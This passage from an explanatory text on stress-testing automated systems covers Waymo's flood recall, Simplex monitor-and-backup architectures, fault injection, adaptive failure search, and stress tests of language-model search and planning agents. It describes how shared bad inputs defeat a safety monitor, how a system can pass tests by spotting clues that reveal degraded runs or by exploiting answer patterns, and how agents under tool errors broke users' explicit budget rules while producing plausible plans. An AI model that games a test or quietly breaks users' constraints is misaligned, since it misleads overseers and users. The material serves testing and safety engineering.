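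A car may also lose sight of whatever made it stop. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection on the signal of a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the recall filing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the officer was temporarily obstructed and adds that Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. The instruction to stop still applied while the officer was hidden, so the car should have kept it in memory until it saw a signal to go.

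The test for ending a fallback action can be too strict. A car stopped in a live lane may never move if it must first get ten minutes of perfect readings in heavy rain. The designer can set a point at which the car requests help from a person or searches for a better place to wait.

### The Simplex architecture

A capable driving program is usually too complex for engineers to prove safe. The *Simplex architecture* lets them use one under supervision. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about twenty years earlier and argues that such techniques matter more as controllers begin to include machine learning.

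One fallback design has an untrusted main controller, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version for drones in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data and calculate commands continuously. The monitor normally passes on the main controller's commands and switches to the backup when it detects a safety violation.

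The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety limit. A state is *recoverable* if the backup, taking over from there, can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 20 m/s with deep water 30 metres ahead is in an admissible state because it is still on dry road. If its backup can brake at only 4 m/s², the car needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop, so the state is not recoverable.

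Designers often add a margin for how much the situation could change before the monitor's next check. Suppose a car is approaching water at 20 m/s, the backup can brake at 4 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second. If the main controller accelerates at 2 m/s² between checks, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 51 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch to the backup when the gap falls to 53 metres. If it checked only every half second, it would have to switch at about 65 metres. If it waited until 45 metres, the car would enter the water at 6.3 m/s even though the backup braked as designed.

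Control can return to the main program once the system has recovered. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that safe switching depends on how engineers describe the recoverable region. If they make it too small, the backup will take over needlessly, and if they make it too large, the monitor will switch to the backup too late.

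A backup can keep a system moving safely instead of stopping it, which suits aircraft because they need to keep flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general approach, in which the system can return at any time to the last safe path it calculated. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup while the system runs, so it does not have to be verified in advance. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

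*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the monitor and the backup to work correctly in every control cycle. A crash in the operating system they share could disable both.

### When the monitor and backup share a bad input

Simplex protects against mistakes by the main controller. It does not protect against a false measurement that makes a dangerous state look recoverable.

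Suppose the sensor that measures the distance to the water reads 15 metres too long, and the monitor uses the same sensor as the main controller. The monitor switches to braking when the reading is 53 metres, but the true gap is only 38 metres. The car brakes at 4 m/s² and enters the water at 9.8 m/s, or about 35 km/h, even though every program has worked as its engineers verified. If fog prevents the water alarm from triggering, the monitor does not account for the water and never switches.

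A backup that takes over in time can also fail if it relies on the same faulty input as the main system. For example, if glare blinds a car's camera, a backup controller that uses that camera to pull over may steer into a barrier. Similarly, MCAS forced the 737 MAX's nose down in response to faulty readings from an angle-of-attack sensor.

A monitor provides much less protection when the same bad input can cause both it and the main controller to fail. Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous mistake on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor independently misses one such mistake in 1,000. Both then fail on one approach in a million. If half of the main controller's mistakes come from a bad input that also always causes the monitor to miss them, both fail on about one approach in 2,000.

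Designers can give the monitor a separate sensor that works on a different physical principle, and program the monitor to treat a missing or old reading as unsafe. They can also widen its margin to cover the largest plausible error. In this example, switching to the backup at a reading of 68 metres would allow for the 15-metre error, but it would take over more often when nothing was wrong.

A fallback action should need as few inputs as possible. An automated car needs much less information to brake in a straight line than to pull over to the kerb, though braking may leave it in a live lane. The car could have both fallbacks, and brake in a straight line only when its sensor data is too poor for it to pull over.

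### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had been stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month (KEDT, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

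Waymo recalled 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems because, on faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting water ahead. It estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo left the entry for the cause blank in its recall report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software misjudged the depth, had no rule requiring a stop, or treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger.

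The car recognised the hazard, so the degradation detector was not the problem. The car then slowed, which is the first step of a graded response. Slowing is a good response to poor visibility, but in deep water a slow car can still float, and it spends longer in the current.

Suppose the water ahead has a 50% chance of being deep, and stopping in the lane has a loss of 100. If driving in slowly still loses 1000 in deep water and nothing in shallow water, its expected loss is 500. Slowing is therefore useful only as preparation for another action. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 10 from 20 mph, so slowing gives it more time to measure the water or turn round. The design then needs a rule that stops the car if the road ahead still looks impassable.

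On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy to all the affected vehicles, restricting where and when they could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's report describes no interim change to what a car does when it encounters water.

Those limits depended on knowing about the flood in time. In Atlanta the following month, more than 2 inches of rain fell during rush hour, and Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that flooding began before any flash flood advisory. About 15 minutes after leaving the church car park, the journalist's car drove into a flooded road at normal speed, by her account. Waymo then paused service in five cities. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith called a pause right in the short term but argued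 that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather.

It is less clear whether Waymo has supplied the recall's final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo that it had not done so and required an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September with software that it said was better at detecting floodwater and rerouting the car, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also mentions updates for detecting floodwater. Neither article identifies the updates as the final remedy, so neither shows that Waymo has met NHTSA's requirement.

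Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake by stopping in the road. In early May, one blocked a lane in Austin at water that human drivers were crossing easily, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that on 18 November two cars blocked traffic on flooded streets in San Francisco before Waymo suspended service there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another car that idled in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Making the cars stop more readily at water will not solve this problem unless they can also choose a better place to stop.

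Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. because of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. Pausing the whole fleet before a storm avoids both kinds of mistake, but only when a forecast gives enough warning. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution had asked in May how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main.

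## Building and running a stress test

Waymo's cars have driven into deep water and have also blocked the road at water that other drivers were crossing. A car that never moved would pass a test that checked only whether it entered deep water. Testers need to find out whether a system changes its decision when a fault makes that necessary and keeps it when the fault makes no difference.

They do this with *stress conditions*, each of which is a specified fault or gap in the inputs or action set, at a stated severity. The numbers for the car are again invented for illustration.

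### Listing the stress conditions

Hazard analysis, past incidents and the operational design domain each suggest conditions that the other two may miss.

In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team takes each input in turn and applies prompts such as "none", "less" and "late". For the car's depth gauge, "none" could mean a lost message, "less" a reading that is too shallow, and "late" an old measurement. The team works out what the car would do in each case and keeps the cases that could injure someone.

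When testers base a test on a past incident, they should copy its mechanism rather than its details. On the A320 that crashed off Perpignan, two frozen sensors outvoted a working one. A car with three depth gauges could fail in the same way, so a test should freeze two of them at the same reading.

The operational design domain sets the limits to test around. If it excludes visibility below 50 metres, testers should try 55 metres and 45 metres, because the car has to detect when it has left the domain.

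ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It uses the term *triggering condition* for a specific circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour. For the car approaching the dip, the triggering condition is fog, which exposes a weakness in the water sensor, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on. The same fog would not cause this in a car whose sensor could detect water through it, so testers should look for each sensor's weaknesses and then for the conditions that expose them. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a gauge that freezes because of a broken circuit. A stress test should include both kinds of problem, since the decision procedure receives a bad reading either way.

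The table lists six conditions for the car. Unless a row mentions an operator or creeping, the car can only proceed or stop.

| Condition | Starting point | Fault | Right action before | Right action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Clear air, silent alarm | The alarm misses 50% of deep water instead of 5% | Proceed | Stop |
| Frozen reading | The gauge reads 20 cm | The gauge repeats that value for 3 seconds | Proceed | Stop |
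| Lost map | Clear air, silent alarm, lay-by nearby | The car cannot find the lay-by and can stop only in the lane | Proceed | Proceed |
| Lost operator link | Fog, with a reliable answer due in a minute | No answer can arrive | Ask | Stop |
| Missing option | Fog, with creeping on the list | Testers delete creeping from the list | Creep | Search for a minute, then stop |
| Two faults, one cause | Fog affects the alarm, but the operator can see the water | Fog also blurs the camera, so the operator misses 80% of deep water | Ask | Stop |

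Losing the map changes the right action in fog but not in clear air, so testing each fault alone would miss the change. With fog and no map, the probability of deep water is 2.6%. The car should then stop if it can reach the lay-by, where stopping has a loss of 20, but proceed if it can stop only in the lane, where the loss is 100.

Six conditions make 15 possible pairs, and the number grows quickly as the list gets longer. Testers should start with faults that share a common cause, such as a power failure, because they coincide far more often than independent faults.

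### Setting the severity

Testers should state severity in physical units, such as metres of visibility or seconds without a reading. A setting like "fog level 3" or "50% blur" has meaning only within one piece of software, so testers can't compare it with a weather report. Using physical units takes some work. For a car with a water alarm, for example, engineers have to measure how well the alarm performs at each visibility before they can say what the car should do.

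| Visibility | Deep water the alarm misses | Probability of deep water after silence | Right action |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 500 m | 5% | 0.3% | Proceed |
| 200 m | 15% | 0.8% | Proceed |
| 100 m | 30% | 1.6% | Proceed |
| 60 m | 40% | 2.1% | Stop |
| 30 m | 50% | 2.6% | Stop |

The levels of degradation tested should be closest together where the right action or the system's performance changes. A frozen gauge matters after about 1.5 seconds, so tests at one, two and three seconds are more useful than tests at ten, twenty and thirty. The performance of the combined camera and lidar program that Kumar and colleagues tested fell steeply only after it had lost 60% of its lidar points, so a test at 50% alone would have missed the drop.

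A missing option can't be measured in physical units, so testers can instead report how much worse the best remaining option is. If the car can't creep in fog, the lowest expected loss rises from 3.1 to 20, or to about 16 if the car first spends a minute searching.

A stress test should also include runs at zero severity, with the fault-injection software switched on but changing nothing. If the car behaves differently in those runs than it does with the software off, the testing equipment is causing part of the effect, perhaps by delaying messages.

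### Running each case twice

To measure the effect of a fault, testers run each case with and without it, for example on 100 approaches to water by a vehicle. They keep the road, traffic, speed and water depth the same in both runs, and in a simulation they also reuse the same random numbers.

| | Right with the fault | Wrong with the fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right in the clean run | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong in the clean run | 2 | 8 |

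The car made the wrong decision in 18 degraded runs, but in 8 of those cases it also did so without the fault. The fault caused the other 10 wrong decisions and happened to correct 2 elsewhere. A tester who ran only the degraded cases would have blamed the fault for all 18. Testers here would also need about twice as many runs to measure the effect equally well if they used different approaches for the clean and degraded runs instead of pairing them.

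Some programs make different choices when given the same case twice. Testers should therefore repeat the clean run as well as the degraded one, to learn how often the program's choices differ between clean runs.

Paired runs also become less comparable as they continue. If the car slows down in fog, it reaches the next junction later and meets different traffic. A collision there is a consequence of the fault, but it depends partly on luck, so testers should record the first decision after the fault as well as the final outcome.

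### Cases where the right decision changes

Suppose a stress test for a self-driving car has 100 cases, each with a fault. The car should stop in 50 of them and drive on in the other 50. A program that ignores every fault and a program that stops whenever anything looks unusual would each get 50 cases right. Testers need to report the two groups of cases separately, because the average is the same for a car that drives into floods and a car that blocks traffic.

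Testers have to decide the right action before the run, using only the information the car could have had. In fog, the water is shallow about 97% of the time after a silent alarm, but the car should still stop. If testers marked each decision by the water's actual depth, they would penalise most of the correct stops.

The right action can also depend on a disputed loss. If the designers can't agree whether stopping in a lane has a loss of 50 or 100, testers should work out the right action for each value. Cases where the two actions differ belong in a third group, because a system marked wrong there may have failed only because of the value the testers chose.

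### Keeping the fault from announcing itself

When a sensor message is lost in a test, the program should receive the same input as it would if the message were lost on the road. If the test software replaces the message with a field called "sensor removed", the program can respond to that label without detecting that data is missing. Less obvious clues include a file name containing "fog", a depth of −999 that the real gauge never sends, or a gap that always begins exactly ten seconds into the run.

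Testers should keep clues that the real fault would produce. If a broken gauge fails its self-test in service, the stress test should include that failure. To find clues that come only from the test setup, testers can train a simple classifier to separate clean runs from degraded ones using only file names, timings and message formats. If the classifier does better than chance, and the real fault would not explain the difference, the setup is revealing which runs are degraded.

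A system can also do well on a test by exploiting a pattern in the right answers. In the exam questions that Bedi and colleagues altered, "None of the other answers" was always correct. A car would learn a similar shortcut if every test with an unfamiliar road layout ended in deep water. Mixing clean and degraded runs in random order, with each action correct in some runs of both kinds, removes most of this advantage.

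### Simulation, replay, hardware and field trials

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the car behaves through a whole encounter, including a crash, over thousands of cases | Whether real fog affects the sensor as the simulated fog does |
| Replay of recorded data | How the program copes with real sensor noise | What would have happened if the car had acted differently |
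| Fault injection on hardware | Whether the actual computers and wiring handle the fault in time | How weather and water affect the sensors |
| Field trials | How the whole system works in real surroundings, with people | How often very rare failures occur |

A simulation can reproduce its designers' mistakes. If they believe that fog halves the alarm's detection rate, the simulated fog will halve it, and passing the test will show only that the car can handle the fog they assumed. Real recordings avoid that problem, but if the program brakes, the recorded images will still show the car approaching the water at its original speed. Replaying recordings is therefore best for testing the degradation detector, the estimate of the water's depth and the first decision.

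When testing real hardware, engineers can unplug the gauge, delay its messages or lower its supply voltage. A program may recover from a lost gauge immediately in simulation, but the real computer may take four seconds to restart. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 80 metres in that time. Lowering the voltage might also freeze the gauge and cut the operator link at the same time, revealing a shared cause of failure that was missing from the simulation.

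In a field trial, engineers might drive the car towards a flooded trough on a closed track, with a fog machine running. They may manage only ten runs a day, and the wind will change the fog between them. These runs are most useful for checking the simulation. Engineers should test the same cases on the track and in the simulation, and if the simulated car stops where the real one drives on, they should correct the simulation before trusting its other results.

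### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a large field test of robots that find and assess injured people. Its three-year Triage Challenge ended with a final from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. Fourteen teams were due to compete, according to Tucker's *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (2026).

DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes a test with two parts. In one, teams faced four separately scored "gates": locating casualties, a quick first assessment, a detailed examination of injuries, and measuring vital signs. The vital-signs gate was optional but counted towards a team's total (DARPA, 2026). In the other part, robots worked alongside medics for a joint score. Separate scores help testers find the cause of a failure, because they cannot tell how well a robot would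 have assessed injuries if it never located the casualty.

Team RoboScout from the University of Maryland won the $1.5 million top prize with drones and robot dogs carrying colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones, according to Herschbach's *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (2026). The team's semi-final consisted of two 25-minute scenarios with two medics, one after a tornado by day and the other after an attack on a military base at night. RoboScout and the medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, a Polish summary of an Ars Technica report. The team also identified three people who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

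DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the event had "decisively proven" that teams of people and machines do better than the alternatives. The comparison with unaided medics supports this claim for RoboScout, but that team won, so its results overstate what a typical entry could do. People also controlled its robots manually for almost 40% of each run, so the final is better evidence about people and robots working together than about the robots' own decisions. Actors and manikins played the casualties, and DARPA's programme manager said developers still had to check their models on data from real trauma patients.

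The previous event, which ended in October 2025, tested degraded conditions more directly. Kristen Smith's *DARPA Triage Challenge Names DART, MSAI as Top Performers in Second-Year Event* (2025) describes two scenarios, a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush, with smoke, darkness and obstructions. DARPA says a team's score was the number of injury components it identified correctly, minus penalties for wrong reports. The columns follow DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage*.

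| Team | C-130 crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

Four of these seven teams did better at night. DART's score fell by nearly two-thirds from the day scenario to the night one, while UAS-DTU's more than doubled. The scenarios also differed in layout and injuries, so darkness may not explain these changes. To measure the effect of darkness, DARPA would have to run the same scene by day and by night.

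A separate competition that year came closer to testing missing inputs. According to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, programs predicted which patients would soon need life-saving treatment in three runs: one with expanded health records, one with basic records and one with vital signs alone. DARPA reports that Team AUSTERE scored 9.45 with expanded records, 15.17 with basic records and 9.59 with vital signs alone, while the leading team, MSAI, scored 25.87 with expanded records and 25.99 with basic ones. The expanded records apparently didn't help MSAI and may have worsened AUSTERE's predictions, though the comparison is fair only if the patients in each run were equally difficult. DARPA also excluded treatments that came too soon after a prediction, which avoids giving credit for warnings that leave no time to act.

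### Searching for rare failures

A fixed list of conditions covers only the failures that testers thought of. If a car fails on one approach in 100,000, 10,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of finding any failures. Testing every combination of conditions takes too long. With five quantities, such as visibility and speed, at ten levels each, there are 100,000 combinations, which would take 69 days to test at one minute each.

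An *adaptive search* uses the results so far to choose the next test. The tester first runs cases spread across the whole range of conditions and uses the results to train a fast program, called a surrogate, to predict which conditions will make the real system fail. The tester then runs more cases around those conditions, retrains the surrogate with the new results included, and repeats. If the car fails at 60 metres of visibility and 20 m/s, for example, the tester might try 65 metres at 20 m/s and 60 metres at 18 m/s to find where failure begins.

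A search that only follows its own predictions will keep returning to the same weakness. Testers therefore choose a share of tests, usually written ε, at random. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a framework called IRTest. IRTest draws a share ε of its tests from the ordinary mix of conditions and the rest from cases where the surrogate's predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold.

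The tests of IRTest used three simulated games. In the first, three predators must catch their prey before time runs out. In the second, three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. In the third, a two-legged walker must cross pits, stumps and grass without falling. Each surrogate was first trained on a different version of the players, or a different control program, from the one under test, so it predicted failures poorly at first. The table gives each surrogate's average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the surrogate ranks failing cases above the others.

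| Game | Before testing | After 150,000 tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predators and prey | 0.081 | 0.156 |
| Travel to landmarks | 0.119 | 0.592 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.182 | 0.267 |

The surrogate improved greatly in one game but remained weak in the other two. Few testers of a real vehicle could run 150,000 tests, so Yang and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer. It combines three existing surrogates and mainly adjusts the weight given to each. After 10,000 tests, it scored 0.146, 0.541 and 0.223 in the three games, better than retraining a single surrogate on the same number of tests. But one of the three surrogates had learned from the same system they were testing, and it scored 0.151, 0.668 and 0.214 on its own without any further tests. The method therefore mostly found the good surrogate it already had, and a tester with a new car may not have one.

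The results for the predator game also show why random tests matter.

| Share of random tests | Predicted failures that were real | Real failures the surrogate predicted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 35% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 15% | 42% |

Without random tests, the surrogate's predictions were right most often, but it identified only a tenth of the failures. A tester who judged the search by its success rate would have chosen the setting that missed the most failures. Yang and colleagues point out that any share of random tests above zero will eventually reach every kind of failure. But with a 20% share, the search needs five million tests on average to reach a one-in-a-million case that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

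IRTest varied starting positions and terrain but did not degrade what the players could observe. The method should also work for sensor faults, since a tester can vary their severity too, but these games don't test that.

### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Suppose an adaptive search runs 1,000 tests on the car and finds 161 failures. The search is designed to pick dangerous approaches, so this result does not mean the car fails on 16% of all approaches. Many of the failures may also come from the same fault under slightly different conditions.

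*Importance sampling* can correct for the choice of tests. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of condition *s* in ordinary driving and *q*(*s*) the probability that the search selects it. Each result then receives a weight:

*w*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

Estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*sᵢ*) × *Yᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of tests, and *Yᵢ* is 1 if test *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the search selects a condition 80 times as often as it occurs on the road, each test of that condition gets a weight of 1/80.

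In IRTest's design, the weight takes only two values. Let *c* be the share of ordinary driving that the surrogate considers dangerous:

Weight of a suspect case = 1 / [ε + (1 − ε)/*c*]

Weight of any other case = 1/ε

If *c* is 1% and ε is 20%, these weights are about 0.0125 and 5. About 802 of the 1,000 tests will be suspect cases and the other 198 will not be.

| | Tests | Failures | Weight | Contribution to the failure rate |
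|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspect cases | 802 | 160 | 0.0125 | 0.20% |
| Other cases | 198 | 1 | 5 | 0.50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 161 | | 0.70% |

The estimated failure rate is 0.70%, compared with 16.1% for the raw count. Most of that estimate comes from one failure among the cases that looked safe. If that test had gone well, the estimate would have been 0.20%, and one more such failure would have raised it to 1.2%. Testers should report how much of an estimate comes from a few heavily weighted results, and run more random tests if the share is large.

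If a search never includes a condition that can occur on the road, *q* is zero there and weighting cannot make up for the missing results. An adaptive search changes *q* as results come in, so the software has to save the probabilities it used for every test, including the tests that the system passed.

The largest practical difficulty is usually estimating *p*, which requires knowing how often fog, speed and a frozen gauge occur together in ordinary driving. If suspect cases actually make up 3% of driving instead of 1%, the same test results imply a failure rate of 1.1%. Yang and colleagues had to approximate *p* with data from their surrogate systems, and they used the weights to correct the surrogate's training, not to estimate how often the system fails. For deliberate attacks, there may be no stable *p*.

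Search is still the better way to find faults that engineers can repair. A repair may work only on the cases that prompted it, so engineers then need to test it on new cases that were not used in the search.

### Degraded evidence for search agents

The same procedure works for programs whose inputs are documents. A *search agent* is a language model that looks up information in several steps before it answers. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the agent's search engine with a program that writes one document for each query. The tester can then separately control whether the source looks trustworthy, whether the document is relevant, and whether its facts are correct.

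Severity was set by the share of documents with the desired property, which was 100%, 50% or 0%. Varying one property at a time gave seven scenarios, including a fully reliable one. Each of the 12 systems received the same 400 questions in every scenario, 200 from each of two collections, for a total of 33,600 runs, so each run in a degraded scenario was paired with the same system's run on the same question in the fully reliable scenario.

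The systems answered an average of 66% of questions correctly with documents at the 100% level. At the 0% level, they answered 30% correctly, averaged over the three properties, and their computing cost nearly doubled as many of them kept searching.

When every document was irrelevant, the share of confident wrong answers from the agent Search-R1 rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. Another agent, SpiqaDR, abstained from answering in 38.0% of runs, up from 8.5%, but in only 15.2% when the documents were relevant but false. False information was harder to reject than useless information. Similarly, a car has more trouble detecting a believable wrong depth than a missing one.

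Untrustworthy sources had little effect on several agents. Search-R1 stayed between 78% and 80% correct even when every page appeared to come from a misleading or fake news site. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, became more cautious, but in its most thorough setting the share of runs that reached the limit of 100 searches rose from 32.0% to 62.7%. In DeepStress's summary score, an agent gets the same credit for reaching that limit as for admitting ignorance. The difference matters for a car approaching water, because continuing to gather information does not stop the car.

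Some agents answered correctly even when every document was false. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5-mini in its medium setting still got 60% right. On BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of harder and more recent questions, performance fell almost to zero. To explain the difference, Rousseau and colleagues tested the models without search and found that the models already knew many of the HotpotQA answers. Other stress tests need this third run too. A car that passes with a blinded camera may be following its map, which testers can check by removing the map as well.

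The clean runs included some documents with errors. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, and in 13 of 69 judgements they found errors in documents that were supposed to be accurate. These errors probably make the effect of false documents look smaller than it is. The study also didn't test combinations of faults. All 12 systems use small models, so the failure rates may not apply to larger ones.

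### Unreliable tools

Testers can also make the tools that supply evidence unreliable while leaving the content of the evidence alone. Jiang and Tang (2026) did this in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* using TravelPlanner, a test in which language-model agents plan trips using databases of flights, hotels and restaurants. In the "noisy tools" condition, they randomly added temporary service errors, incomplete results and small formatting mistakes. A separate condition kept the tools working but extended the task beyond 50 steps without corrective feedback.

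Both changes reduced the share of constraints that the agents' plans satisfied. The drop was larger for explicit user requirements, such as a budget or a ban on flying, than for common-sense ones, such as visiting cities in a reasonable order. An agent under stress could therefore produce a plan that looked sensible but broke the user's rules, and a tester who checked only whether the plan was plausible would have missed many of the failures.

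Jiang and Tang interpret the finding as evidence of "agentic pressure", a tension that builds as obstacles make it harder to complete a task within the rules. Simpler explanations also fit. An incomplete result may omit the price that an agent needs to stay within budget, and repeated errors fill its working text with material that can crowd out the original instructions. To distinguish between these explanations, testers could add errors that disappear on a second attempt, so that the agent loses time but no information, and compare them with results that stay incomplete.

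After a temporary error, the agent should try again and produce the same plan as in the clean run. If a price never arrives, the agent should tell the user that it cannot confirm the budget. A test that accepts only a finished plan would wrongly mark that answer as a failure.

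## Scoring a stress test and deciding whether a system passes

A stress test records what the system observed, what it did and what happened in each run. Testers have to decide from this record whether people can use the system, and in which conditions. The numbers for the car and for systems A and B are invented for illustration.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a car approaches 1,000 dips in fog, its water alarm stays silent each time, and the water is deep at 26 of them. Driving on every time is right in 974 cases, an accuracy of 97.4%, while stopping every time is right in only 26. But if each drive into deep water counts as a loss of 1,000 and each stop as a loss of 20, driving on loses 26,000 in total and stopping loses 20,000. Driving on has the higher accuracy despite being more dangerous, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

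An average can also hide a condition in which the car always fails. If fog makes up 1% of the test runs, a car that gets every foggy run wrong can still score 99%. Testers therefore need to report several measures separately for each stress condition.

### Performance against severity

Testers can plot the error rate or average loss at each level of a fault, starting from zero. The graph shows how well the system works without the fault, how quickly it gets worse as the fault increases, and at what level the error or loss crosses the testers' limit.

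*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) measured this in simulations of vehicles that warn each other by radio about hazards such as flooded roads, with some vehicles sending false reports. A new system called CREST weighs each report by the sender's trust score, the sender's distance from the hazard and the report's age, and postpones a decision when the evidence is weak. The earlier systems TCEMD and HTEMD always decide once they have a report. The table gives the share of cases each system decided wrongly under one kind of attack, counting only cases with at least one report.

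| Share of vehicles attacking | CREST | TCEMD | HTEMD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 4.3% | 14.5% | 41.3% |
| 40% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 71.5% |

The two earlier systems, HTEMD and TCEMD, have almost equal error rates without attackers, but when a quarter of vehicles send false information, HTEMD makes nearly three times as many errors as TCEMD. If testers allowed errors in 5% of cases, CREST would pass with 25% of vehicles sending false information and fail with 40%. An average of the three rows would not show these differences, and it would describe real traffic only if the three levels of attackers were equally common.

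### Regret and the fully informed driver

Testers can score a single decision by its regret, which is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best available action, given only the information the car had. Driving on in fog has a regret of 6.2, even if the water turns out to be shallow, and stopping in clear air has a regret of 17.3. Regret is calculated from the losses assigned to each outcome, so a tester who thinks the needless stop should not count for more would need to change those losses.

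Regret depends on which actions are listed, so testers should also calculate it with any unlisted options included. Stopping a car in fog has zero regret if the only alternative is to proceed, but a regret of about 17 if the car could also have crept forward with a probe.

In fog, a driver who knew the water's depth would have an expected loss of only 0.5. That is an unfair pass mark for a car that doesn't know the depth, because its expected loss is at least 20 whether it proceeds or stops. The comparison still helps find the cause of a loss. A car that drives on in fog has an expected loss about 26 higher than the informed driver's. About 6 of this comes from a bad choice, which better software could avoid, and about 20 comes from missing information, which would have to come from a better sensor or an operator.

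Copying a fully informed driver can make a system worse. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024) trained a driving program to imitate an expert program with full knowledge of a simulated town. The expert slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked cars. When the researchers made the expert brake later, once the pedestrian was easier to see, programs trained on its driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians. The expert's own collision rate did not change.

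### Detection delay and calibration

Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the system's recognition of it. An average delay is misleading if it leaves out faults the system missed. Suppose detector X finds 60 of 100 frozen depth gauges after half a second on average and misses the other 40. Detector Y finds all 100 after one second on average, including 97 within the 1.5 seconds that the car can safely wait. X has the shorter average delay, but Y detects a larger share of all faults in time. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's simulations, CREST took an average of 288 seconds to exclude an attacker and TCEMD took 624, but HTEMD excluded almost no attackers, so its average delay would not be meaningful.

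Testers also need enough cases in each condition to detect poor calibration near the threshold for action. If the car estimates a 1% chance of deep water in fog when the true figure is 2.6%, it will drive on when it should stop. A small test may not reveal this, because finding deep water twice in 100 approaches would be unsurprising at either rate. The difference would be clear in 1,000 approaches, where testers would expect about 26 cases instead of 10.

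### Error rate against the share of cases decided

A system that can defer may make fewer errors simply because it decides fewer cases. Suppose systems A and B face the same 1,000 cases, with a loss of 50 for each error and 5 for each deferral.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases decided | 1,000 | 700 |
| Cases deferred | 0 | 300 |
| Errors | 80 | 21 |
| Errors as a share of decided cases | 8% | 3% |
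| Errors as a share of all cases | 8% | 2.1% |
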